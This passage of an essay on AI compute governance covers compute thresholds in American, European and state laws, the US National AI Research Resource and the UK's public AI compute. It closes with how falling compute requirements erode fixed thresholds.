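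She also complained that laws did not explain how to count training compute. Some models consist of many "experts", only a few of which process any given input, and it was unclear whether all of them should count. This seems a smaller problem than she suggests, because a count of the operations actually performed in training includes each expert only when it is used. It is harder to decide what to count when one company continues training another's model, or when a product combines several models that are each below the threshold.

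Hooker proposed instead that regulators rank models every year on an index combining compute with other measures of risk, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere For AI policy primer based on her essay, likewise recommends "dynamic" thresholds, along with clearer rules for counting compute. A ranking would always give regulators some current models to examine. But a developer could not know before training whether a model would rank in the top tenth, so the rule could not easily impose duties at that stage. The result would also depend on which models were ranked, since including thousands of small ones would push more medium-sized ones into the top tenth.

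### Replies to the critics

Defenders of compute thresholds have mostly conceded that compute is a crude measure. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because the two kinds can work together. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the count for improvements in algorithms. This would correct the threshold's drift as algorithms improve, but companies would have to agree on how much to adjust for each improvement, and the measure would lose some of the simplicity that made compute appealing.

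In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) cite Hooker and accept that thresholds are imprecise. They looked for ways developers could build a powerful model while staying below the threshold. One is distillation, in which a large model's outputs are used to train a smaller one that can be nearly as capable. The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that this loophole may not work in Europe, because the AI Act also lets officials classify a model by its performance on benchmarks. The American order did not include a benchmark test.

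Another complaint, made in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that thresholds encourage companies to use less compute to escape scrutiny. The incentive exists, but it is probably small for a reporting rule, because a company that can halve the compute for a $100 million run would already save $50 million by doing so. The incentive would be much stronger if crossing the threshold meant waiting months for a licence.

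Efficiency gains and the compute spent running models are bigger problems for the filter argument. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the second as a threat to the whole approach. Transformer proposes counting other kinds of compute as well, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though it admits that the latter is "a bit of a fudge". It leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run, which depends on their purpose. A government that wants to spot a new danger should raise the threshold along with the frontier, but one that wants to stop the danger from spreading has to lower it as training becomes cheaper, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

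### The thresholds in law by 2026

In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with models or clusters above the order's general thresholds. It had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when the order's revocation ended the developers' reporting duties. The short-lived "AI diffusion" rule also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, to control exports of unpublished model weights. This rule was close to Muehlhauser's first idea but set a lower threshold.

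In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, the two figures in "Frontier AI Regulation". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he questioned whether cost and compute were the right test. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which also uses 10^26 operations. Hooker had warned that initial thresholds tend to persist once governments adopt them, and California enacted this one after the order that introduced it had been revoked.

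| Law | Threshold (operations) | H100s for a 100-day run at 40% of full speed | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 29,000 | Report plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| Same, biological data | 10^23 | 29 | Same | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 2,900 | Notify, test, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | In force |
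| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 29,000 | Publish information on models, report critical incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 29,000 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a developer to add up the compute of the original training run and of any later training it applies to the model, which settles one of Hooker's questions about counting. The law also reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anderljung and colleagues had expected the compute threshold to single out companies that could afford to comply, but it does this less well each year as computing power gets cheaper. If prices keep falling at their past rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2023 will cost about $25 million in 2028. The revenue test keeps the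 heaviest duties off small companies as training gets cheaper, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

The European duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and OpenAI publicly summarises its safety measures under the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The threshold determines which developers must report "serious incidents" under Article 55, but it is uncertain what counts as one. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

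The EU's lower threshold also commits it to overseeing many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and 81 of them with more than 10^26, and that the number added each year will still be rising. An office that can examine a handful of models thoroughly may be unable to do so for 165. The Commission could raise the threshold, but the rules would then no longer automatically cover some models of a size now presumed to pose systemic risk.

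## Public compute for researchers: the US National AI Research Resource

Some compute policy concerned researchers who had too little compute, rather than the developers with large amounts of it to whom compute thresholds and customer checks apply. OpenAI's analysts suggested more public funding for academics in 2018, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended public computing so that outsiders could test companies' claims. The largest American proposal of this kind was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the federal government would supply computing power, data and technical help to people outside the big companies.

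### The compute divide

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tried to measure how the shortage of compute had affected universities. They collected 171,394 papers presented at 57 leading computer science conferences, ten of them on AI, between 2000 and 2019. In 2012 AlexNet, trained on graphics processors, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Few researchers had expected this, so universities and companies had not prepared for it. Afterwards AI research increasingly needed specialised hardware, while most other computer science research did not.

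Ahmed and Wahed used this difference to estimate the effect of the change. They fitted a statistical model to data from the 47 conferences in other fields and from each AI conference before 2012, then used it to predict how many papers each group of institutions would have presented at the AI conferences if nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the gap between this prediction and the actual number.

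| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all fields | Estimated yearly change per AI conference since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 23 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 |

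The losses are relative to the prediction, so the lower-ranked universities may not have published less than before, but they missed out on the field's growth. Companies expanded mostly by working with universities. They added about 41 joint papers per conference each year, compared with 8 papers of their own. They added 26 joint papers with the top 50 universities and 4 with the 200 universities ranked 301 to 500.

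Ahmed and Wahed checked the method by repeating the analysis as if the shock had hit software engineering conferences, or had come in 2009. They found no effect on the large companies' output in either case. With a different university ranking, the loss was similar for universities ranked 201 to 300 but no longer statistically significant for those ranked 301 to 500.

The study is fairly convincing evidence that the rise of deep learning moved AI publishing towards companies and elite universities, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. After 2012 AI research also needed large datasets, which companies often kept private, and specialists, whom companies could pay far more. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. They tried to isolate the effect of compute by analysing the papers' wording, and found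 that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did, but deep learning needs data and specialists too. They attributed the divergence to compute only "in part", but still suggested that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud".

### From a research cloud to a federal plan

In 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) campaigned with 22 leading computer science universities and members of Congress from both parties for a national research cloud. Congress ordered a task force, in a defence law enacted on 1 January 2021, to study whether the idea was feasible and advisable and to draw up a plan.

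That June, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, and the White House science office launched the task force to design the resource. It had 12 members, four each from universities, government and private organisations. They included Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford HAI, the main campaigner for the resource, and Andrew Moore, a vice-president at Google Cloud, a likely supplier.

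The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost of the NAIRR at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart. Equipment bought in each round would last six years. The organisation running the resource would cost $55–65 million a year, and outside evaluation would cost another $5 million a year.

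The total comes to about $430 million a year. By the task force's figures, private investors put about $93.5 billion into AI in 2021, more than 200 times as much. Much of that money went on things other than compute, but the gap is so large that the resource could not have brought universities level with the leading companies, though it might have given many more people access to useful equipment.

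The main users would be researchers, teachers and students at American universities and colleges, along with staff of non-profits and government bodies. Start-ups and small businesses could join if they held certain federal research grants. A single website would give users access to supercomputers, commercial clouds, datasets, software, places to test AI systems, and training. A separate secure zone would hold legally protected data, such as personal records.

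The task force wanted agencies to share control. A majority of its members chose NSF as the administrative home, but a committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy. NSF would pay an independent, non-governmental organisation to handle daily operations. Supercomputing centres, cloud companies and other providers would compete for federal money to supply machines. According to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023), users could get computing time either through an award from a federal agency's quota or by applying to the operator, which would use peer review and treat small starter projects separately from large ones.

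The task force wanted both "capacity", meaning enough compute for many users, and "capability", meaning enough for somebody to train a very demanding model. Both would draw on the same chips, and the plan left the hard choice between them to whoever allocated the compute. Repeating GPT-3's training would take about 11,000 H100-days, enough to give 1,100 researchers ten days each on one H100.

In July 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have established the resource in law. Congress did not pass it before its term ended in January 2025. President Biden had directed NSF in an October 2023 executive order to start a pilot within 90 days, and NSF launched it in January 2024. Companies provided some of the resources. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot continued after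 the order was revoked in January 2025.

### The objection that public money would go to the largest companies

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two New York research institutes that study technology's effects on society, had predicted this dependence. They told the task force that the resource would "entrench, rather than challenge" corporate control of AI. They argued that nobody independent of the large technology companies could build enough computing capacity in the short or medium term, so the government would have to rent it from the companies whose power it wanted to balance.

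Besides money, the critics were concerned about researchers' dependence on cloud companies, which they expected to make the companies harder to regulate. These companies provide the software and working environment for AI research as well as computing power, so a researcher who learns to work on one company's platform comes to depend on it. The critics also pointed to the resource's backers. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, chaired the national commission on AI that promoted it, and the commission's members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. John Etchemendy, a co-director of Stanford HAI, had told *Science* that building a government supercomputer centre would be a mistake because it would be "obsolete within a few years".

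The institutes also rejected the assumption that a lack of compute is the main constraint on AI research. Lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had done much of the work on AI's harms without large computers. The institutes wanted Congress to consider spending the money on such research and on scholarships for underrepresented students. They warned about large models' energy use and about opening government data to researchers before anyone had shown how to protect privacy. FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* reported their call to pause the launch.

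The task force continued its work and concluded that the resource was feasible and advisable. Its plan addressed some of the critics' concerns. Commercial clouds would be one kind of supplier among several, an ethics board would help set rules for reviewing projects, and civil-society groups could use the resource to study AI's effects on society. But companies could still sell computing to the resource, help fund it and advise it, and the plan's account of industry's role set no limit on how much the resource could depend on any of them.

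The objection seems overstated as a claim about money, since even the whole $2.25 billion would have added little to businesses the size of the cloud companies. The claim about dependence is stronger, but researchers might depend on these companies without the programme too. Ahmed and Wahed found that universities were already working with companies much more than before, and that elite universities got most of the benefit. A professor who gets time on Microsoft's machines from a public panel owes Microsoft less than one who gets it from Microsoft directly. This advantage shrinks if the companies donate the computing, as some did for the pilot, since they can stop donating.

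Publicly run supercomputers would reduce dependence on cloud companies, but their operators would still have to buy chips, most likely from Nvidia. AI Now broadened its argument about market power in a 2023 report and did not think the pilot had answered that argument. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, remained sceptical that the programme would democratise AI.

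### What researchers said they lacked

CSET surveyed AI researchers, mainly in June 2022, about what they would do with more resources. Neither the task force's plan nor the critique had shown this for most researchers. CSET published the results in April 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and its chief finding was that people are the main resource. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues later presented the survey in a conference paper, *Resource Democratization* (2024).

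The team listed 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI conferences and journals since 2016, and added 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 274 worked in universities, 120 in companies and 14 in government.

Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 per cent said they would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

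The survey found a smaller divide between university and company researchers than one might expect. Academics had spent less on computing for their most demanding project but reported similar numbers of GPU-hours (hours of use multiplied by the number of chips). They were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions.

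People who already used a lot of compute were the most worried, especially those in universities. Gelles and colleagues concluded that if everyone can apply for public compute through NAIRR, the heaviest users may be the keenest to apply and the best able to use it. NAIRR could then widen the gap between them and other academics.

These findings need some caution because only about 1.3 per cent of the people on the list completed the survey, and people who answer a survey about compute may not be typical. The academics on the list had also all published in leading venues. If Ahmed and Wahed are right that a shortage of compute keeps some people out of those venues, the survey would have missed many of the people the shortage hurt most.

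Researchers also adapt their plans to the compute they have. One respondent wrote of deliberately choosing projects that did not need more resources. Such a researcher may truthfully report that compute never stopped a project, although it determined which projects they considered. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, though 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason. Counting GPU-hours also ignores differences between chips. By BIS's scoring, an hour on an H100 is worth about three on an A100, so similar totals can represent very different amounts of computing.

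Even with these limits, the survey is evidence against the idea that compute is what most AI researchers lack. CSET concluded that governments could not use compute as "an all-purpose lever" for AI progress, either by supplying it at home or by withholding it abroad. This finding weakens the argument for overseeing frontier models less, because that argument depends only on training the largest models requiring a great deal of compute. But the survey suggests that export controls will leave much of China's AI research unaffected.

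Musser (2023), the survey report's lead author, wanted policies suited to the whole field, "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". This was reasonable in 2023, but language models have since become central to the field. Respondents answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and researchers who work on large models today may well give compute a higher priority.

When asked what the government could usefully provide, respondents chose grants most often (325 people), then compute (268), data (238) and technical staff (148). One respondent wanted "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware". Researchers can spend grants on whatever is scarcest, which partly answers Anderljung's 2021 question of why a government should give academics compute instead of money. A government may still get a better price by buying compute in bulk, and can guarantee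 access when commercial clouds are full, but the survey gives little reason to make compute the default.

### Wider access and tighter control

Sastry and colleagues classify both subsidised academic computing and limits on chip supply as allocation, because both change who can develop AI, but the aims are nearly opposite. Supporters of NAIRR think too few people shape the technology, while those who favour licences and chip controls worry about what developers might build, and a regulator can watch a few developers more easily than thousands.

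In practice, giving researchers public compute conflicts less with regulating compute than it may appear to, because the two policies mostly concern different amounts. A public programme would almost never give one project enough compute to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A public resource also makes some oversight easier, since its operator knows who its users are and has read their proposals. Academics with enough compute can also test companies' models, which helps a regulator that has few experts of its own.

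Biological models are an exception, because a public resource could easily give a university laboratory the few dozen H100s needed to reach the executive order's lower threshold for them. The same order, which also launched the NAIRR pilot, would have required the laboratory to report such a model. The task force wanted projects reviewed for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, which is a different test from whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. A government could add a test for pathogen risk by attaching safety conditions to the compute it supplies.

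Openness is another source of conflict. Academics are expected to publish, and a public programme has good reasons to encourage them to release their models, but compute rules cannot control models once they are released. Universities could also face competition for hardware, since a compute reserve like the one Sastry and colleagues imagined would probably raise prices for them too.

### The resource in 2026

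By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of researchers and students, and had over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. These figures do not include chip-hours, so they do not measure how much of the compute divide the pilot has closed.

That month NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* lists its duties as overseeing suppliers, running the national portal, and training and supporting users. The centre will do much of what the task force wanted from its independent operator, but it comes late. In January 2023 the task force told Congress that the resource could begin operating within 21 months if it received enough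 money, Federal News Network reported. The choice of two university centres weakens the 2021 prediction that the large technology companies would dominate, although private partners still supply part of the computing.

Federal spending has taken a different form from the one the task force proposed. In 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional AI hubs, saying that access to AI infrastructure was "highly uneven". NSF will fund coordination, training and teaching, while states, universities, philanthropists and companies pool resources to provide the computing. In July NSF also awarded $83 million for scientific data systems that complement NAIRR. Together, the two sums are about 7 per cent of the task force's proposed budget, and little of the money seems intended for chips. The task force's goals included a more diverse group of researchers and more trustworthy AI,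 whereas the 2026 announcements emphasise scientific discovery and American competitiveness.

NSF no longer expects to supply the most powerful systems. Ellen Zegura, its acting head of computer science, said in January 2026 that the agency would be "priced out" of the highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wanted researchers to have broad access to systems one level down, close enough to the top that they could test an idea and then take it further. This is a sensible aim if CSET was right that most researchers do not need the largest machines. It is less useful to academics who want to study how frontier models behave during training, since they would need access to a company's models or to computing on a similar scale.

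Earlier in 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to formally establish NAIRR. As of September, the pilot was in its third year and still had no permanent legal status. Until Congress passes the bill and funds NAIRR, the amount of computing available will depend on what NSF can spare each year and what its partners choose to contribute.

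## The UK Future of Compute Review and conditions on public compute

Britain was planning public compute for AI researchers while the American task force was still designing the NAIRR. In June 2022 Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, launched the Future of Compute Review. According to the UK government's *Chancellor launches review of UK’s advanced computing at London Tech Week* (2022), he wanted to know what computing the country needed and how researchers and industry could get it cost-effectively. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice-president of research at Google, led a panel of five from universities and industry. The terms of reference, quoted by The Stack, described compute as "a strategic, all-encompassing resource" for the whole economy.

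Several compute governance researchers sent evidence to the Review. They supported public compute but wanted the government to attach conditions to it. Some also wanted the government to start overseeing the largest private training runs.

### What the panel recommended

The panel published its findings in March 2023 as the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*. It counted 984 Nvidia A100s available to British researchers across three sites. Leonardo, a single supercomputer in Italy, had about 14,000, and Meta had used 21,400 in 2022.

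The most expensive of the panel's ten recommendations was an "exascale" supercomputer by 2026, capable of at least 10^18 operations a second. The panel also wanted a national AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips by summer 2023, open to academic and commercial users. It did not estimate the cost.

The panel wanted enough chips for every British AI researcher to run experiments and for some large training runs. If the chips were A100s running at a third of their rated speed, all 3,000 together could have repeated GPT-3's training in about 12 days, but GPT-4's would have taken around two years. Academics could therefore have used them to train substantial models, but not to keep up with the leading companies.

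The panel wrote one paragraph on oversight. It said that compute-intensive AI posed "novel risks" and that the government "may wish to consider" ethics and safety oversight of such research. It suggested that this could include research on monitoring and verifying how people use compute, the problem Shavit took up the same month. Elsewhere the panel said public systems should let companies share their models securely with selected users. Neither idea appeared among its ten recommendations.

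### Compute or access to models

The suggestion about sharing models resembles one that GovAI researchers had made for the American resource a year earlier. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that researchers would increasingly need access to models that companies had already trained, as well as to compute and data.

Their argument depends on the difference in cost between training a model and studying one. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. Anderljung and his co-authors estimated the cost of the research behind a well-known paper showing that GPT-3 was biased against Muslims. They assumed 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and answers of the same length, for a total of 400,000 tokens, which would cost $24 at OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. Allowing $100 per study to be safe, they calculated that $9.5 million, about the cost of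 training DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, would give each of about 19,000 American doctoral students in AI enough compute for five such studies.

They also expected companies to become less willing to let others download their best models, partly to make money from them and partly to prevent misuse. Researchers would instead use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send inputs to a model on somebody else's computers and receive its outputs. The public resource should therefore run an API platform and let researchers spend their compute budgets on it. The platform would monitor for suspicious use and require an application for the riskiest models. It could also let researchers train a model further on their own examples or analyse its inner workings without obtaining the weights.

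This proposal is clearly better than a grant of compute for an auditor who wants to know whether a commercial model gives biased or dangerous answers. Training a similar model would cost millions and would not answer the question, because the auditor's model would differ from the company's. But the company can decide which experiments to allow, and if it hosts the model, it may see the auditor's questions. Tracing a bias to its source would also require information about the training data, which an API does not provide.

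Anderljung and his co-authors thought the hardest part would be persuading companies to take part. They suggested attracting them with payment, strong security and the prospect of gaining public trust. They also proposed starting the platform with models built by academics, though these were the models that least needed outside scrutiny.

An academic who needs to train a model from scratch gets little from such a platform. The Review describes researchers at Imperial College London and DeepMind who used neural networks to approximate the equation that governs molecules. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours, which would have occupied all 984 of Britain's public A100s for 36 days, and they used a German supercomputer instead. Their industrial partners could not provide the machines, and commercial clouds were too expensive and linked their chips too slowly. An existing model would not have helped,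 because they were building a new kind of model. Existing models also don't help anyone who studies how changes to the training data alter what a model learns.

The forecast about downloads was only partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their leading models behind APIs, but Meta, DeepSeek and others have published weights. Researchers can study these models without a company's permission, although they need hardware to do it. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, takes more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a suitable Nvidia server cost $199,000 at launch. Public compute is therefore useful for scrutinising models as well as training them, at least when the weights are public.

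### GovAI's evidence of August 2022

The server price comes from *Future of Compute Review*, the evidence that Heim and Anderljung (2022) submitted to the Review for GovAI in August 2022. They advised the panel to ask how best to support academic AI research instead of assuming that the answer was compute. They left open whether grants or bulk purchases of compute would work better, but noted that universities' purchasing rules might make it difficult for academics to buy enough compute themselves, which favoured bulk purchases.

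They were firmer about conditions. If Britain set up a compute fund, they wanted "tiered access", with researchers who received larger awards facing more review of their plans to foresee and prevent harm. They used training compute as a rough guide to a model's potential for harm, and had proposed the same thing to the American task force. The idea resembles Avin's sliding scale of checks but is easier to apply to a public resource, because the government already decides who gets the compute and can refuse without passing a law.

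They also recommended that the fund be able to host models behind an API, so that people could use publicly funded models without being able to copy them. As an example of misuse, they described scientists who had used a drug-discovery model to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. Several of the results were predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. An API could have blocked any result above a set toxicity. Tiered access would probably not have helped, since the model produced these results within six hours on a company's own server. Conditions based on the amount of compute need to be combined with conditions based on the subject of the research.

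Another submission came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, with co-authors from Cambridge and Anthropic. In *Future of compute review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) asked for more academic compute, especially for research on AI safety and beneficial uses. They also suggested that companies report their largest training runs.

The panel had asked for this kind of advice in its call for evidence, which included a question about the risks of wider use of compute and how to reduce them.

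### The joint response of March 2023

After the panel reported, five researchers published a reply calling the Review a "missed opportunity". Jess Whittlestone came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung from GovAI, and Girish Sastry from OpenAI. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, welcomed the research resource, which several of them had supported in their evidence, but complained that the Review did not address how to govern the use of compute. They made four proposals:

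- The AI Research Resource should require users who want more compute to show that they will use it responsibly, or to accept outside review.
- AI companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them.
- Compute providers should check the identity of customers who use very large amounts for AI, consult blacklists, and consider whether a customer might use the compute to abuse human rights.
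- The resource should offer academics API access to leading companies' models as well as compute.

The complaint was mostly fair. The panel had mentioned research on monitoring, but only as an option for the government. However, two of the proposals concerned private companies, and the panel's main task was to advise on the supply of computing. The government could have set conditions on its own resource through the terms of use, but compulsory reporting and customer checks would probably have needed legislation.

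Whittlestone and her co-authors gave no number for either threshold, which made the proposals easier to support but harder to assess. They expected customer checks to affect only "a handful of customers". They suggested starting reporting with a voluntary pilot among companies "particularly committed to responsible development", though the government would have learned least from this about the developers with most to hide. OpenAI would have been an obvious candidate for the pilot, and the response quoted its February statement on large training runs. Sastry was therefore proposing a burden on his own employer, though the company had already endorsed it in principle.

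### What the government did in 2023

The government moved quickly to increase the supply of compute, promising around £900 million in the March budget. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government* describes this as money for an exascale computer, while techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published* says it also covered AI computing. In November the government announced the details of Isambard-AI, a Bristol machine with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, and a smaller system in Cambridge called Dawn.

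The government was more cautious about oversight. In a white paper at the end of March, it proposed relying on existing regulators rather than a new AI law. But in the accompanying consultation, it asked whether measuring compute could help govern foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build on. By December it had not required anyone to report a training run or check a cloud customer.

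The government came closest to following the response on access to models. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety work. In November he hosted an international summit on AI safety, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test them. These steps gave the state some of the scrutiny that Whittlestone and her co-authors wanted, without a compute threshold. But the companies gave access voluntarily, and to government testers rather than academics in general.

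### What the resource offers and requires in 2026

Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025, two years after the panel's deadline, and gave the research resource more capacity than planned. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government, and each contains a version of the H100. By BIS's scoring, the chips together have nearly six times the capacity of 3,000 A100s. The first stage cost £250 million.

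Use is free, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, awards most of the computing time. The limits below come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Those for start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund come from DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The last column assumes the chips run at a third of their rated speed.

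| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours | Operations in the largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any sector | Up to 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| AI Open Access | Projects in priority areas of science | 50,000–1.4 million | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Sovereign AI | Selected start-ups | Up to 1 million | 1.2 × 10^24 |

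The largest award provides enough compute to repeat GPT-3's training about five times, which is only a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But about 83,000 hours would reach the lower threshold that the revoked American order set for biological models, and "engineering biology" is one of the priority areas for AI Open Access.

Under UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), each applicant reviews up to five other proposals, and UKRI uses the reviews to sort proposals into three tiers. It gives compute time to the top tier first and then to the middle tier, partly by lottery if there isn't enough. One of the four criteria covers ethical or responsible research and how applicants will manage it. UKRI can also pause a project to make room for urgent national needs.

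These conditions are weaker than the tiered access that GovAI proposed. The ethics criterion lets reviewers mark down a careless project, but the same criteria apply to requests for 50,000 hours and for 1.4 million. The reviewers are other applicants, who may be experts in a field such as fusion but know nothing about misuse. Start-ups can get nearly as much time through Sovereign AI, which the government describes as acting like a venture capital fund and cutting through red tape.

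The routes award computing time but not access to companies' models. The resource is therefore much more useful to academics who want to train a model than to auditors of commercial models, who still depend on the access companies choose to offer.

Early results are good by the government's own measures. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which found that 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. These users received free computing, so their answers probably overstate the programme's benefits. BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* lists "safer AI" among the aims the evaluators had to assess, but the results Salmon reports concern output, skills and partnerships.

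Capacity met demand during the period evaluated, but new allocations, particularly to Sovereign AI's start-ups, were beginning to strain it. The government has promised to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030. In January it announced £36 million to expand the Cambridge site sixfold (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026).

Estimates of how much Britain needs are less reliable. Salmon also reports a study in which another consultancy, Technopolis, estimates that current British demand is 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of it. That would be around 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million a year. Either the two figures are based on different measures or at least one is badly wrong.

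In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also announced funding to give developers of open-source AI access to compute (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). Open models help academics who have no agreement with a company. But GovAI had wanted publicly funded models with serious potential for misuse to be accessible only through an API.

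## The objection that falling compute needs would defeat the controls

Hwang noted in 2018 that better methods might let developers do the same work with less compute. By 2023 this had become one of the main technical objections to compute governance.

Researchers improve training methods, so developers need fewer operations each year to reproduce a given capability. Chips also improve, so each operation costs less. A rule tied to a fixed number of operations or chips therefore covers the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but misses those who reach it a few years later. A government can lower the limit, but it then has to supervise more and more people, nearly all of them harmless, eventually including anyone with a good home computer.

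Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that number falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, training takes 10^26 / r^t operations. For the table, suppose also that the first run costs $100 million and that a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years.

| | Today | In three years, if needs fall threefold a year | In three years, if needs fall sixfold a year |
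|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| H100s for a 100-day run at 40% of full speed | 29,000 | 1,070 | 134 |
| Cost of the run | $100 million | $1.3 million | $160,000 |

A cautious government might set its limit at a tenth of the compute the capability needs today. That margin would last ln(10) / ln(r) years, which is about two years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. In Shavit's design, smaller runs also require more inspections. To keep detecting runs that produce this capability after three years, inspectors would need roughly 27 times as many inspections at the slower rate and 216 times as many at the faster one, even if the stock of chips had not grown.

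### How fast the requirement falls

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute later methods needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times fewer operations than in 2012, and the requirement had halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

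The choice of target affects the answer a great deal, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out. Early methods can reach an easy target if somebody gives them more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. Early methods may never reach a hard target, so better methods seem to contribute nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one equation to the published results of 124 image-recognition models. In their equation, accuracy depends on "effective data" and "effective compute", and the second of these is

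C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(compute).

They estimated b at 0.159 and c at 0.154. A year of better methods therefore raises C by as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, so the compute needed to reach a given C halves every eight months. When they refitted the equation to many resampled versions of the data, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 months. At the average, compute needs fall 2.5-fold each year, and the interval runs from 1.4-fold to roughly tenfold. Both rates in the table above are within that range.

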